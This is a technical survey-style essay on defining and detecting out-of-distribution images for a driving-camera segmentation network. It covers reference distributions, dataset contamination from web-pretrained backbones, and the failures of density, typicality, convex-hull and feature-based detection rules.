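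The ODD can include scenes that are missing from the training data, and vice versa. Suppose the ODD is German city streets in daylight, without heavy rain or snow, and the network is trained on Cityscapes. A bright street in January, with bare trees and a low sun, is inside the ODD, but it may well be unusual relative to the training data because Cityscapes has no winter images. The Cityscapes training set also includes images from Strasbourg and Zurich, which are outside Germany and therefore outside this ODD.

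Hodge and colleagues want training data to be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced relative to the ODD. Cityscapes is incomplete for this ODD because it has no winter images, and part of it is irrelevant because it was recorded in Strasbourg. The lack of winter images seems much more serious, since a network is unlikely to get worse at German streets by learning from a few French ones.

### Three candidate references

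Images from a driving camera could be compared with the collected dataset, the process that produced it, or the operational design domain (ODD). These options differ mainly in what a person needs to check an image against them.

| Reference | How to check an image against it | A, new city | D, street in India | G, dead part of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected dataset | Compare it with the training files | In-distribution, if a close resemblance is enough | OOD | OOD |
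| Collection process | Read the records of routes, dates, camera and selection rules | In-distribution, if the process covers similar cities | OOD | OOD, if the team would have discarded the frame |
| ODD: German city streets, daylight, no heavy rain or snow | Consult a map, a clock and a weather report | In-distribution, if the city is in Germany | OOD | In-distribution |

Image G shows the differences between the candidates most clearly. It contains a solid white block, which no training file has, so it is OOD relative to the dataset. Whether it is OOD relative to the collection process depends on whether that process includes choosing which frames to label. The Cityscapes camera could have failed during a drive and produced G, but people chose the labelled frames by hand and would presumably have discarded it. G is within the ODD because the street, light and weather are all as specified,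 so a car that monitored only its ODD would keep driving with part of its view missing.

All three candidates make D OOD, but for different reasons, and their results could easily differ. If the manufacturer extended the ODD to Hyderabad, D would fall inside it, but the network would be no better at segmenting D. D might also be quite ordinary relative to a different dataset, such as Mapillary Vistas. *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) describes Mapillary Vistas as a set of 25,000 labelled street images from around the world, taken in different weather and seasons with phones as well as cameras.

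The choice should depend on what the team wants to know. A monitor in the car has to work from pixels, so the dataset is the practical reference. Outsiders with the same files can also repeat the comparison. The ODD is a better guide to whether the car should be on a given road. The collection process matters most for accuracy figures, because accuracy measured on held-out images applies to new images only if a similar process produced them.

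### How well a dataset represents the road

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* that this last condition almost never holds, and that there is therefore little statistical basis for using held-out test images as evidence of safety.

The target population is all N images that the model could receive, and the model's true accuracy is its average accuracy over them. Nobody can test them all, so developers test a sample of n images. In a random sample, chance alone decides which images are included. For most image datasets, people choose categories, sometimes set a number of images for each, and then collect whatever is convenient. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling. Cityscapes resembles a quota sample because its sets are balanced and its frames were picked by hand.

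Goldman and Tsotsos then use a formula from survey statistics for the mean squared error of the measured accuracy:

MSE = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here ρ is the correlation, over the whole population, between an image being in the sample and the model being right about it. It is positive if the sample favours easy images. The variance of the model's correctness, σ², is at most 1/4. For a random sample, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1) and the formula reduces to roughly σ²/n, so the error shrinks as the sample grows.

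For other samples, they try a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists consider small, and suppose the developers have tested half the population. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 1/4 = 1/400, and its square root is 5 percentage points. A random sample of only 100 images would give the same error. They conclude that getting within 5 points of the true accuracy means testing at least half the population. Developers could not test half of a population of 10²⁰ images.

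The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed correlation. The paper also gives an upper limit of n/(N − n) for E[ρ²] when the sample is less than half the population. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore possible only if the sample is at least about 1% of the population. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.000003. Using 0.1 in the formula would give a typical error of more than a million percentage points, which is impossible because accuracy lies between 0 and 100%. The claim about half the population is an artefact of assuming the same correlation for all sample sizes, including those too small to allow it.

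The main worry still applies to how people choose test images. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the population, and images that it gets right are twice as likely to enter the test set as images that it gets wrong. Its measured accuracy will be about 1.8 / 1.9, or 95%, so its error rate will look about half as high as it is. Testing a billion images instead of a thousand won't remove this bias if people choose them the same way. The size of the bias depends on how strongly the selection favours easy images, not on how small a fraction of the population is tested.

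Goldman and Tsotsos also show that if we don't know how the images were selected, the best general bound on the typical error is about 50 points, which is useless. They infer that measured accuracies are likely to be far from the truth, but a bound that permits a large error isn't evidence that the error is large. Their better evidence is that classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test images that other researchers had collected by the original procedures.

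Their target population also depends on a choice of reference. A plain average over all possible images counts a freak arrangement of traffic as much as a common one, which doesn't match the conditions any car drives in. They mention that the images could be weighted by likelihood. These weights are essential for a driving camera, and someone has to choose which roads, cars and years to take them from.

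They allow one exception, which suits driving fairly well. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, the collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, provided they change little from year to year. Similarly, a car fleet could keep randomly chosen frames from everything its cameras record in one city. That would give an unbiased estimate for those cars in that city, until something like the scooters arrived, but it would not be enough to prove the cars safe. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of one failure in 10⁸ driving hours for road vehicles, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million randomly sampled hours without a failure.

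### Networks that learned from the web first

The Cityscapes network described so far was trained on only one set of images, but many current networks are trained on at least two. Developers take a backbone, the part that turns an image into features, from a model that someone else has trained on a large collection. They then train the whole network or just the final layers on street images. For years the large collection was usually ImageNet, whose contents are public, but now it is often a huge sample of the web.

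*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods for making segmentation networks work on kinds of images they have not trained on. Older methods aim to extract general features from the labelled street images. Newer methods assume that the backbone already has general features and aim to preserve them. They use the labelled images mostly to adapt the backbone to the task, so those images are a poor guide to everything the network has learned from.

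The hidden part of a backbone's training data can closely resemble a test set, as in *DINOv2*, a family of backbones from Meta. According to *DINOv2* (2023), the team wanted web images that resembled well-known research datasets, including the Cityscapes training set. They sorted hundreds of millions of images into 100,000 clusters by visual similarity. From each cluster that matched more than three images of a given dataset, they took 10,000 images, up to one million per dataset. Cityscapes reached that limit, which is an average of 336 web images for each of its 2,975 training images. The collection also contains 1.4 million street photographs from the Mapillary platform.

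The DINOv2 team did not add Cityscapes to the training data, and they removed near-duplicates of both the training and test images in their evaluation datasets. In the narrow sense, then, DINOv2 was not trained on Cityscapes, but *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes DINOv2's training data as closely aligned with the standard evaluation tasks, which seems fair.

More recent collections follow the same pattern. *DINOv3* (2025) reports selecting 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, and again adds Mapillary street images. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a collection of 161 million images, which was built with Cityscapes as one of the search examples and includes 1.46 million Mapillary images. An engineer who downloads a backbone trained on one of these collections can read how the collection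 was built but cannot easily find out how many images of foggy streets it contains.

### What still counts as unseen

Researchers often test generalisation by training a network on one street dataset and treating others as unseen. *Exploring Probabilistic Modeling Beyond Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does this with five datasets that share 19 classes, testing each trained network on the other four. Calling those four datasets unseen is reasonable if the rest of the network's training data contains few street images, but it is at best unproven if the backbone was trained on web data.

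Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Set Pivot Learning*, consider the assumption that test data is unseen obsolete for street segmentation. They found that web-trained backbones generally beat earlier methods, even when the backbones' parameters were frozen while the rest of the network was trained. They admit that it is hard to establish whether this is because the backbones had already been trained on images of the test streets. Instead of calling the test data unseen, they propose the terms "knowledge set", for the labelled data available for training, and "application set", for the data on which the model will be used.

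The new names avoid a false claim, but a safety engineer would also want to know whether any of the network's training images showed fog. The knowledge set contains only labelled data, so the billions of web images belong to neither set. An engineer could therefore specify both sets correctly and still not know whether the network had been trained on fog.

Schwonberg and Gottschalk are stricter about a related practice. Some methods that learn from computer-generated streets and are tested on real ones also use real photographs to vary the style of their training images. In their survey, Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that this makes results hard to compare and avoids the problem that the methods are meant to solve. If the objection applies to a few photographs, it seems to apply also to a backbone that learned from millions.

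*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much such exposure matters for recognising drawings. It distinguishes sample contamination, where copies of test images are in the training data, from domain contamination, where the training data contain other images of the same kind. Earlier work had removed near-copies of several test sets from a web collection and found that CLIP models trained on the rest still recognised drawings and paintings well. But about 12 million of the remaining images, at least 6.4%, were still such renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs instead, it did markedly worse on renditions, so much of what had looked like OOD generalisation came from having seen renditions in training.

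Removing near-duplicates of Cityscapes from a web collection is the same kind of cleaning, and it leaves other photographs of foggy streets in place. To learn whether a backbone can generalise to fog, someone would have to remove the foggy images and train again, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings. Few teams could afford to do that at the scale of current models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

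*Contextures* (2025) argues that these collections are so large that test samples missing from them are very unlikely, so it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which familiar groups of images become more or less common. This is plausible for a street in India, but less plausible for G, because people rarely post photographs from broken sensors, or for any vehicle that appears after the collection ends. Even where the claim holds, it may not help much. If one image in a hundred million shows a crate on a motorway, the crate is technically a familiar subpopulation, but the model may have learned nothing from it.

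In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found evidence that having similar images in the pretraining data is not enough for a model to classify an image accurately. They looked for a way to predict how accurate CLIP-based classifiers would be on images from new sources after further training. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour among 400 million web images predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, which is how closely CLIP's features for the image matched its features for the correct label before the further training, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones.

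Teterwak and colleagues call the well-aligned images "in-pretraining" and the others "out-of-pretraining". The names are misleading, since a poorly aligned image may have thousands of near neighbours in the web collection. Alignment reflects how well the model learned an image, much like the gaps B in Hodge and colleagues' diagram, and measuring it requires the correct label, which a car on the road does not have. Their experiments tested whole-image classification, so the result may not apply to segmenting street scenes.

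*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) probably offers the most workable definition for such networks. It gives each stage of training its own reference distribution. An input is OOD relative to a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, and OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD relative to any stage that matters for the task. The paper also classifies each reference distribution by how much of it a user can see. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part is available, and unobservable if there is no sample.

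For a Cityscapes network with a DINOv2 backbone, image D is OOD relative to the street training data and probably in-distribution relative to the web images. The reverse could be true of an infrared image if the team had many labelled infrared frames for the later training stage and the web collection had almost none. The street training data can be inspected in full, but the web data only in part, so any claim about D and the web images remains a guess. The definition makes this difference in evidence clear, but someone must still decide which training stages matter.

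### One reference, several backbones

A monitor can use a web-trained backbone even when the network it protects does not. Keser and colleagues built their density-based monitor this way, and chose their four backbone families partly because, they report, none was trained on the test images. That rules out sample contamination, but domain contamination is still possible because of how the DINOv2 team searched for images.

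The monitor's results depended heavily on the backbone. With the same reference images, the same type of density model and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary Cityscapes frames, the monitor accepted 84% of the frames in denser fog when it used features from one DINOv2 model. With features from Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from text descriptions, it accepted 17%. The DINOv2 features did distinguish the Indian street images from the reference images, and the monitor accepted almost none of them.

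These two backbones differ in design as well as in training data. A closer comparison in the same study uses one architecture, ResNet-50, trained either on ImageNet or as part of CLIP on web images with captions. The ImageNet version accepted 28% of the frames in denser fog, and the CLIP version accepted 47%. The order reversed on real streets with lost objects, where the ImageNet version accepted 62% and the CLIP version 36%. The training methods also differ, so the data may not fully explain these differences.

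An image like C can therefore be OOD or in-distribution relative to the same 2,975 training images, depending on which backbone is used to extract its features. A team that names the Cityscapes training set as its reference also has to specify the features it uses to compare images.

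## Why probability and distance in image space do not settle the question

After choosing a reference distribution, a team still needs a rule for deciding whether a single image is OOD. Under the textbook rule, an image x is OOD if its density p(x) is below a threshold λ. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies this way, and developers often set λ so that 95% of in-distribution images have densities above it. The rule would be convenient if it worked, because it needs no class labels or examples of OOD images.

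### A narrower distribution

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a counterexample that uses a single number in place of an image. The reference distribution is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned its density exactly. The OOD data come from N(0, ε²), which has the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, ε.

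The logarithm of the model's density at x is

log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2

To average this over a set of data, we only need the average of x², which equals the variance when the mean is 0. The average is therefore −½ log 2π − 1/2 for in-distribution data and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for OOD data. With ε = 0.1, these averages are −1.42 and −0.92, so the OOD data have the higher average log density.

A density threshold does very badly here, even though the density model is exact. If the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution values, it flags only those beyond ±1.96, and an OOD value would have to lie 19.6 of its own standard deviations from the mean to be flagged. Ranking values by low density gives an AUROC of about 6%, much worse than guessing.

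The same thing could happen with the brightness of street images. In the earlier example, training frames had an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose dense fog gives every frame a brightness near 100, with a standard deviation of 2. Each foggy frame then has close to the highest density possible under the training distribution.

Zhang and Wischik still think low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier, meaning a rare draw from the reference distribution. They object to using it for OOD detection, which means deciding whether x came from another distribution, because that other distribution may produce mostly values that are common under the reference.

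### The density peak in 6.3 million dimensions

When the example has many dimensions, samples rarely fall near the point of highest density. If a point's d coordinates are drawn independently from N(0, 1), the density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance from the origin is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so for large d it is usually close to d, and the distance is close to √d.

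A Cityscapes image has d = 6,291,456 values, and a typical sample from a standard Gaussian in that many dimensions lies about 2,508 from the origin. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7 however large d is, so nearly all samples lie between 2,506 and 2,511 from the origin. The log density is about 3.1 million higher at the origin than at a typical sample, yet the probability that a sample falls within half the typical distance has roughly 870,000 zeros after the decimal point.

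Density is probability per unit of volume, and halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2 to the power d. When d is large, the region around the origin has so little volume that almost no samples land there, even though its density is very high. An absence of samples in a region therefore doesn't imply a low density.

Fog moves an image towards this region. Suppose we rescale the pixel values so that the average image is at the origin, and the fog has the same colour as the average image. Fog that lets through 5% of the light then multiplies every value by 0.05, which moves a typical frame from a radius of 2,508 to about 125. Under this model, the density of image C would be far higher than that of the clear street. The pixel values of real street images are not independent draws from a normal distribution, and fog dims distant objects more than near ones, so this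 is only a sketch of how the rule could fail.

### What happened with trained models

Real models have a similar problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained density models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the density these models assigned to the photographs of house numbers in SVHN. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in an image, so lower numbers mean higher density.

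A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on images of house numbers from SVHN. Over the 3,072 values in each image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits in favour of images that look nothing like the training set. Two other types of model gave the same result. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images the lower density. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance, much like a narrow normal distribution inside a wider one.

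Newer models have not removed the effect. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated the test with a modern flow model, which turns random noise into images through an invertible function. Using low density to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 10.5%, and swapping the datasets gave 98%. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 33% for fog and 19% for reduced contrast, so the model usually gave the corrupted images a higher density than the originals.

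Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to the geometry of high-dimensional space, others attribute it to errors in the learned density, and others think simple local patterns dominate the density regardless of what the picture shows. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, the images with the highest density were simple ones with plain backgrounds. If the same is true of street images, an empty road in fog would pass the threshold more easily than a busy crossing in sunshine.

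### The same images in different coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that better models would not fully solve the problem, because even a density with no estimation error depends on how we choose to represent the data.

Cameras commonly store something close to the square root of the light intensity. Suppose the intensity x of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density 1.5 − x. A dark value of 0.04 then has a density of 1.46, and a bright value of 0.81 has a density of 0.69. If the camera stores z = √x instead, no information is lost, because squaring z recovers x, but the dark end of the scale is stretched and the bright end is squeezed. The density of z is the density of x multiplied by 2√x, which gives 0.58 for the dark value and 1.24 for the bright one. Storing the square root therefore reverses which of the two values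 counts as more normal when judged by density.

An invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the amount it stretches the space there. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, some change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so no density threshold can separate one image from another. Other changes can give each point any density we choose. They propose that, with unlimited data, whether an image counts as out-of-distribution should not depend on the coordinates. Density thresholds violate this principle.

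Using stored pixel values as coordinates is a sensible convention, but the convention then becomes part of the definition. Two teams with the same camera, streets and threshold rule could disagree about a frame because one uses the raw sensor values and the other uses the processed file. Le Lan and Dinh recommend explicitly stating the prior knowledge behind such a choice.

### The second distribution

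Probability theory does provide a direct answer to whether an image came from the reference distribution, but the answer requires more than p(x). Let q(x) be the density of the OOD images that the camera may meet, and α the share of all images that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) = αq(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)]

Dividing through by αq(x) shows that the answer depends only on α and the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Li and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

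In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, the likelihood ratio at x = 0 is 10. If half of all data are OOD, a value of 0 has a 91% probability of being OOD. If only one in 100 is OOD, the probability is 9%, although x, p and q are the same. When half the data are OOD, the best rule flags values between about −0.22 and 0.22, which are the last values a density threshold would flag.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test with the same rate of false alarms misses fewer OOD inputs than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Without q, a better estimate of p does not necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues take in-distribution data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1), and flag inputs with low density under a model N(μ, 1). The exact model, with μ = 0, gives an AUROC of about 86%. Moving μ far below zero makes the model fit the in-distribution data badly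 but raises the AUROC to about 92%, because the score then increases in the direction of the OOD data.

They found the same conflict with features from an ImageNet classifier. A mixture of normal distributions fitted the features best when its spread matched the data's, but detection improved steadily as they shifted that spread towards being equal in every direction.

According to Zhang and Wischik, many methods that seem to need only p also implicitly assume a q. Thresholding the density is a likelihood-ratio test with a constant q, which treats OOD images as equally likely everywhere in image space. The result therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, because a q that is constant in light intensity is not constant in the square root of intensity. Another method adds an image's compressed file size to its log density, which implicitly assumes that OOD images are more common the better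 they compress. Others estimate q from a large collection of general photographs.

For the Cityscapes network, choosing q means choosing between looking for fog and looking for lost cargo, as discussed earlier. The value of α also depends on where and when the car drives.

This approach is weak because nobody can write down q for unforeseen objects. Zhang and Wischik leave open which substitutes for q work on many kinds of OOD data. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a case where the OOD inputs differ each time. The likelihood ratio is the right quantity to aim for, but a team still has to specify q to compute it.

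Even a perfect q would need a suitable level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that tracks individual breeds makes every dog look 100 times rarer than every cat. This difference is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals and only needs the categories "dog" and "cat". Similarly, a model of street images might treat an unusual shade of car paint as rarer than a missing lane marking.

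### Typical sets

Some researchers have tried to avoid q by testing whether an image is typical. A typicality test flags an image if its log density is too far from the reference average in either direction. It would flag the origin in 6.3 million dimensions, where the log density is 3.1 million above that average. Bomatter and colleagues found that the test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 10.5% to 79%.

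The test helps only when OOD images have unusual densities. When the OOD images were faces, whose densities overlap heavily with those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 42%. In the house-number experiment, the images that scored as most unusual were in-distribution CIFAR-10 photographs that were simple and had plain backgrounds.

Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what we measure. The origin is very atypical in its distance from the centre, which should be about √d, but the average of its coordinates is exactly the expected value of 0. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a distance of exactly √d, but its average of 1 is about 2,500 standard deviations too high. Typicality tests on the density also depend on the choice of coordinates. In Le Lan and Dinh's uniform coordinates, every point has the same density and therefore passes the test.

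Bomatter and colleagues propose a different test that runs a flow model backwards, from image to noise. An in-distribution image should become noise whose values look like independent draws from N(0, 1). A 32 by 32 colour image gives 3,072 values, enough to test a single image. One statistic checks whether the values follow the normal distribution, and another checks for regular patterns among them. The test ranks each result against those from in-distribution images and uses the more unusual of the two as the final score.

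This test's AUROC was 95% on house numbers and 67% on faces, clearly better than the density's, but only 64% on fog. The model also failed to turn large plain areas into proper noise even in CIFAR-10 images, so a similar test on a driving camera might flag the white block in G and a cloudless sky for the same reason. More fundamentally, many different invertible functions turn the same images into the same noise distribution, and some of them would turn a given house number into ordinary noise, so the result depends partly on which function the training happened to find.

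Any of these scores can be given a guarantee that limits its false alarm rate. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes how ranking a score against held-out in-distribution data turns it into a hypothesis test. For example, suppose a detector scores the 500 Cityscapes validation images and a new frame, and flags the frame if it ranks among the 25 most unusual of the 501. The detector will flag new frames from the same distribution at most 5% of the time, provided they are exchangeable with the validation images. But a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the same guarantee and miss about 95% of OOD images.

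### Distance and the convex hull

Measuring distance from the training images avoids densities, but ordinary distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what has changed in a scene. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all 6.3 million values. Brightening every value by 5, on a scale of 0 to 255, moves a frame by about 12,500. Adding a crate that covers 100 by 100 pixels and differs from the road by 50 in each colour moves the frame less, by about 8,700.

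Another geometric definition would call an image OOD if it lies outside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For single numbers, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and for points on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation, and expect models to do worse outside.

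Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition makes almost every new image OOD. They use a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball lies in the convex hull of the others approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is below it.

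The formula gives about 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions, and a number with about 947,000 digits for Cityscapes images. These numbers are so large because new points nearly always fall close to the surface. In 100 dimensions, over 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the example of points on a circle, where each point is outside the hull of all the others even though they come from the same distribution.

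One objection is that natural images occupy only a small part of pixel space and might vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points along a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The number of points needed for a new point to be likely to fall inside their convex hull still grew exponentially, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole curve. The share of ImageNet test images inside the hull of the training images also fell quickly as they used more features from a trained network. It was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

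The theorem is hardly necessary for raw Cityscapes pixels, because the hull of 2,975 images has at most 2,974 dimensions and so has no volume in a space of 6.3 million dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than samples, because a new point will almost never lie in it. All eight images and practically every validation image are outside the hull.

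Networks nevertheless classify many new images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull cannot be a good predictor of error, and they call for better geometric definitions. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) suggests that distance from the hull may matter more than membership. It puts extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the hull's diameter, and argues that a network's decision boundaries have little room to go wrong when test images are close to the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also describes the extrapolation as significant but limited, and finds that it occurs even with 64 features. The suggestion is plausible, but it relies on pixel distance, which can mislead, as the crate and the brighter street show.

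### OOD data in the gaps

An input can be unfamiliar even when training data surround it. Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, calls a value "inside" OOD if a detector flags it although the training data contain both smaller and larger values. A flagged value is "outside" OOD if it is smaller or larger than all the training values. An input with several features can be inside OOD in one, outside OOD in another and ordinary in a third.

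His example is a model of men's heights trained on data from Bolivia, where the average is 163 cm, and the Netherlands, where it is 184 cm. Men from most other countries fall in between. The gap is shallower than the example suggests, since 173 cm is within two standard deviations of both averages. Visibility gives a clearer case. If a network had learned only from clear frames and very dense fog, the light fog in image B would be inside OOD. A detector that measures distance from the overall average would probably miss it, because an input in the gap can be close to that average.

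The definition is easy to compute but sensitive to outliers. If 999 training values lie between 0 and 1 and one is enormous, a value of 10 counts as in-distribution. Lazebnik therefore offers a second version that divides the training data into two groups, and a value is OOD only if it is OOD relative to both.

He then generated artificial datasets with between 1 and 50 features, left gaps in them and let an automated tool choose a model for each. Outside OOD data increased errors more than inside OOD data on average, in both regression and classification. *Introducing “Inside” out of distribution* (2026), the journal version, reports the same result. Since the data were artificial tables of numbers, it is unclear whether the result holds for images.

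The definition also has nearly the opposite problem to the convex hull when it is applied pixel by pixel. Most pixels are quite dark in some of the 2,975 street images and quite bright in others, so almost any new value lies between two old ones and counts as inside. The crate in E would be inside in nearly every dimension, even though the image as a whole is outside the hull. "Inside" is more informative for a few meaningful quantities, such as visibility or the height of the sun, but someone has to choose them.

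### Learned features and classifier outputs

Most detectors use a trained network's internal features or its outputs instead of raw pixels. Li and colleagues consider these the wrong things to measure. Feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, while output-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about which known class to choose.

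The best-known feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, and gives less weight to differences in directions where the training features vary a lot. Nearest-neighbour and Gaussian-mixture scores, which researchers also use on driving images, are feature-based too. These scores fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish OOD images from the known classes.

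Li and colleagues trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat, since a few animal features were enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. Likewise, training does not require the Cityscapes network to learn what separates a crate from a wall if the training images contain few crates and those are ignored as void.

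Li and colleagues next estimated how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the score. They trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, on labelled in-distribution and OOD features from four ImageNet networks. No real detector has those OOD labels. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on difficult test sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. That term is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate groups that a linear one cannot. But the result is good evidence that some OOD images are hard to recognise from these features.

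When Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the OOD data to keep only the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that were best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. A team that wants to detect both dense fog and lost cargo may therefore need two scores, even if both come from the same network.

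Output-based scores have two further problems. Some in-distribution images are ambiguous, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows several classes, and low confidence is appropriate for them. Some OOD images also receive high-confidence predictions. For example, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence. Across 14 larger networks and three OOD datasets, when the threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, it also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

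Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- Larger networks and more training data helped, but slowly. With the largest DINOv2 backbone, the linear oracle's error on the hardest test set was still over 5%.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for OOD images that resembled the training examples of that class. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
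- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. The same training could make a road network better at flagging crates and worse at segmenting fog.

### Replies to the criticism

Output-based scores often work better than this criticism suggests. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For the Cityscapes network, this constant would be close to the share of training pixels in each class, a much less confident prediction than normal.

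The two findings are compatible. Dogs are close to cats in the features of the three-class network, so there is no reason to expect its predictions to become less confident. The tendency towards a constant should help more with inputs whose features are far from those of all the training data. This fits the observation in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no single score works well on both similar and very different OOD data.

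*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that some failures have a simpler cause. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6% because the supposedly OOD class, memos, was among the classes the network had learned and was also in the detector's reference data. The detector was therefore right to treat memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%.

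The corrected tests nevertheless support Li and colleagues' main point. In 19 settings without this mistake, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated the two groups with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without those labels matched its performance. The network's responses contained the information needed to separate the groups, but the detectors could not isolate it without examples of OOD data.

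### When detection is learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines whether any method could reliably detect OOD data after training only on in-distribution data. In its setup, an algorithm receives samples from a reference distribution and must distinguish new samples of that distribution from samples of an unknown OOD distribution. Its only other information is which pairs of distributions are possible. If the two distributions can produce the same image, some errors are unavoidable, so the paper focuses on pairs that have no images in common.

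The results depend on what else we assume. A problem is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm can reach any desired accuracy given enough samples, where the number needed may depend on the distributions. It is uniformly learnable if, for each desired accuracy, one sample size is enough for all distributions.

| Assumption, in addition to no shared images | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
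|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates the two groups | Yes | Yes, if the size of the reference region is limited |
| The density of one group changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the size of the reference region is limited |
| The reference region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The reference region is convex and the reference distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the size of the region is limited |

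The result in the first row disproves a conjecture from earlier work. Without further assumptions, any finite set of samples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and no rule works for all of them. The positive results come from algorithms that accept an input only if no possible pair makes it OOD. If a minimum distance τ is known, for example, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of a training sample. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

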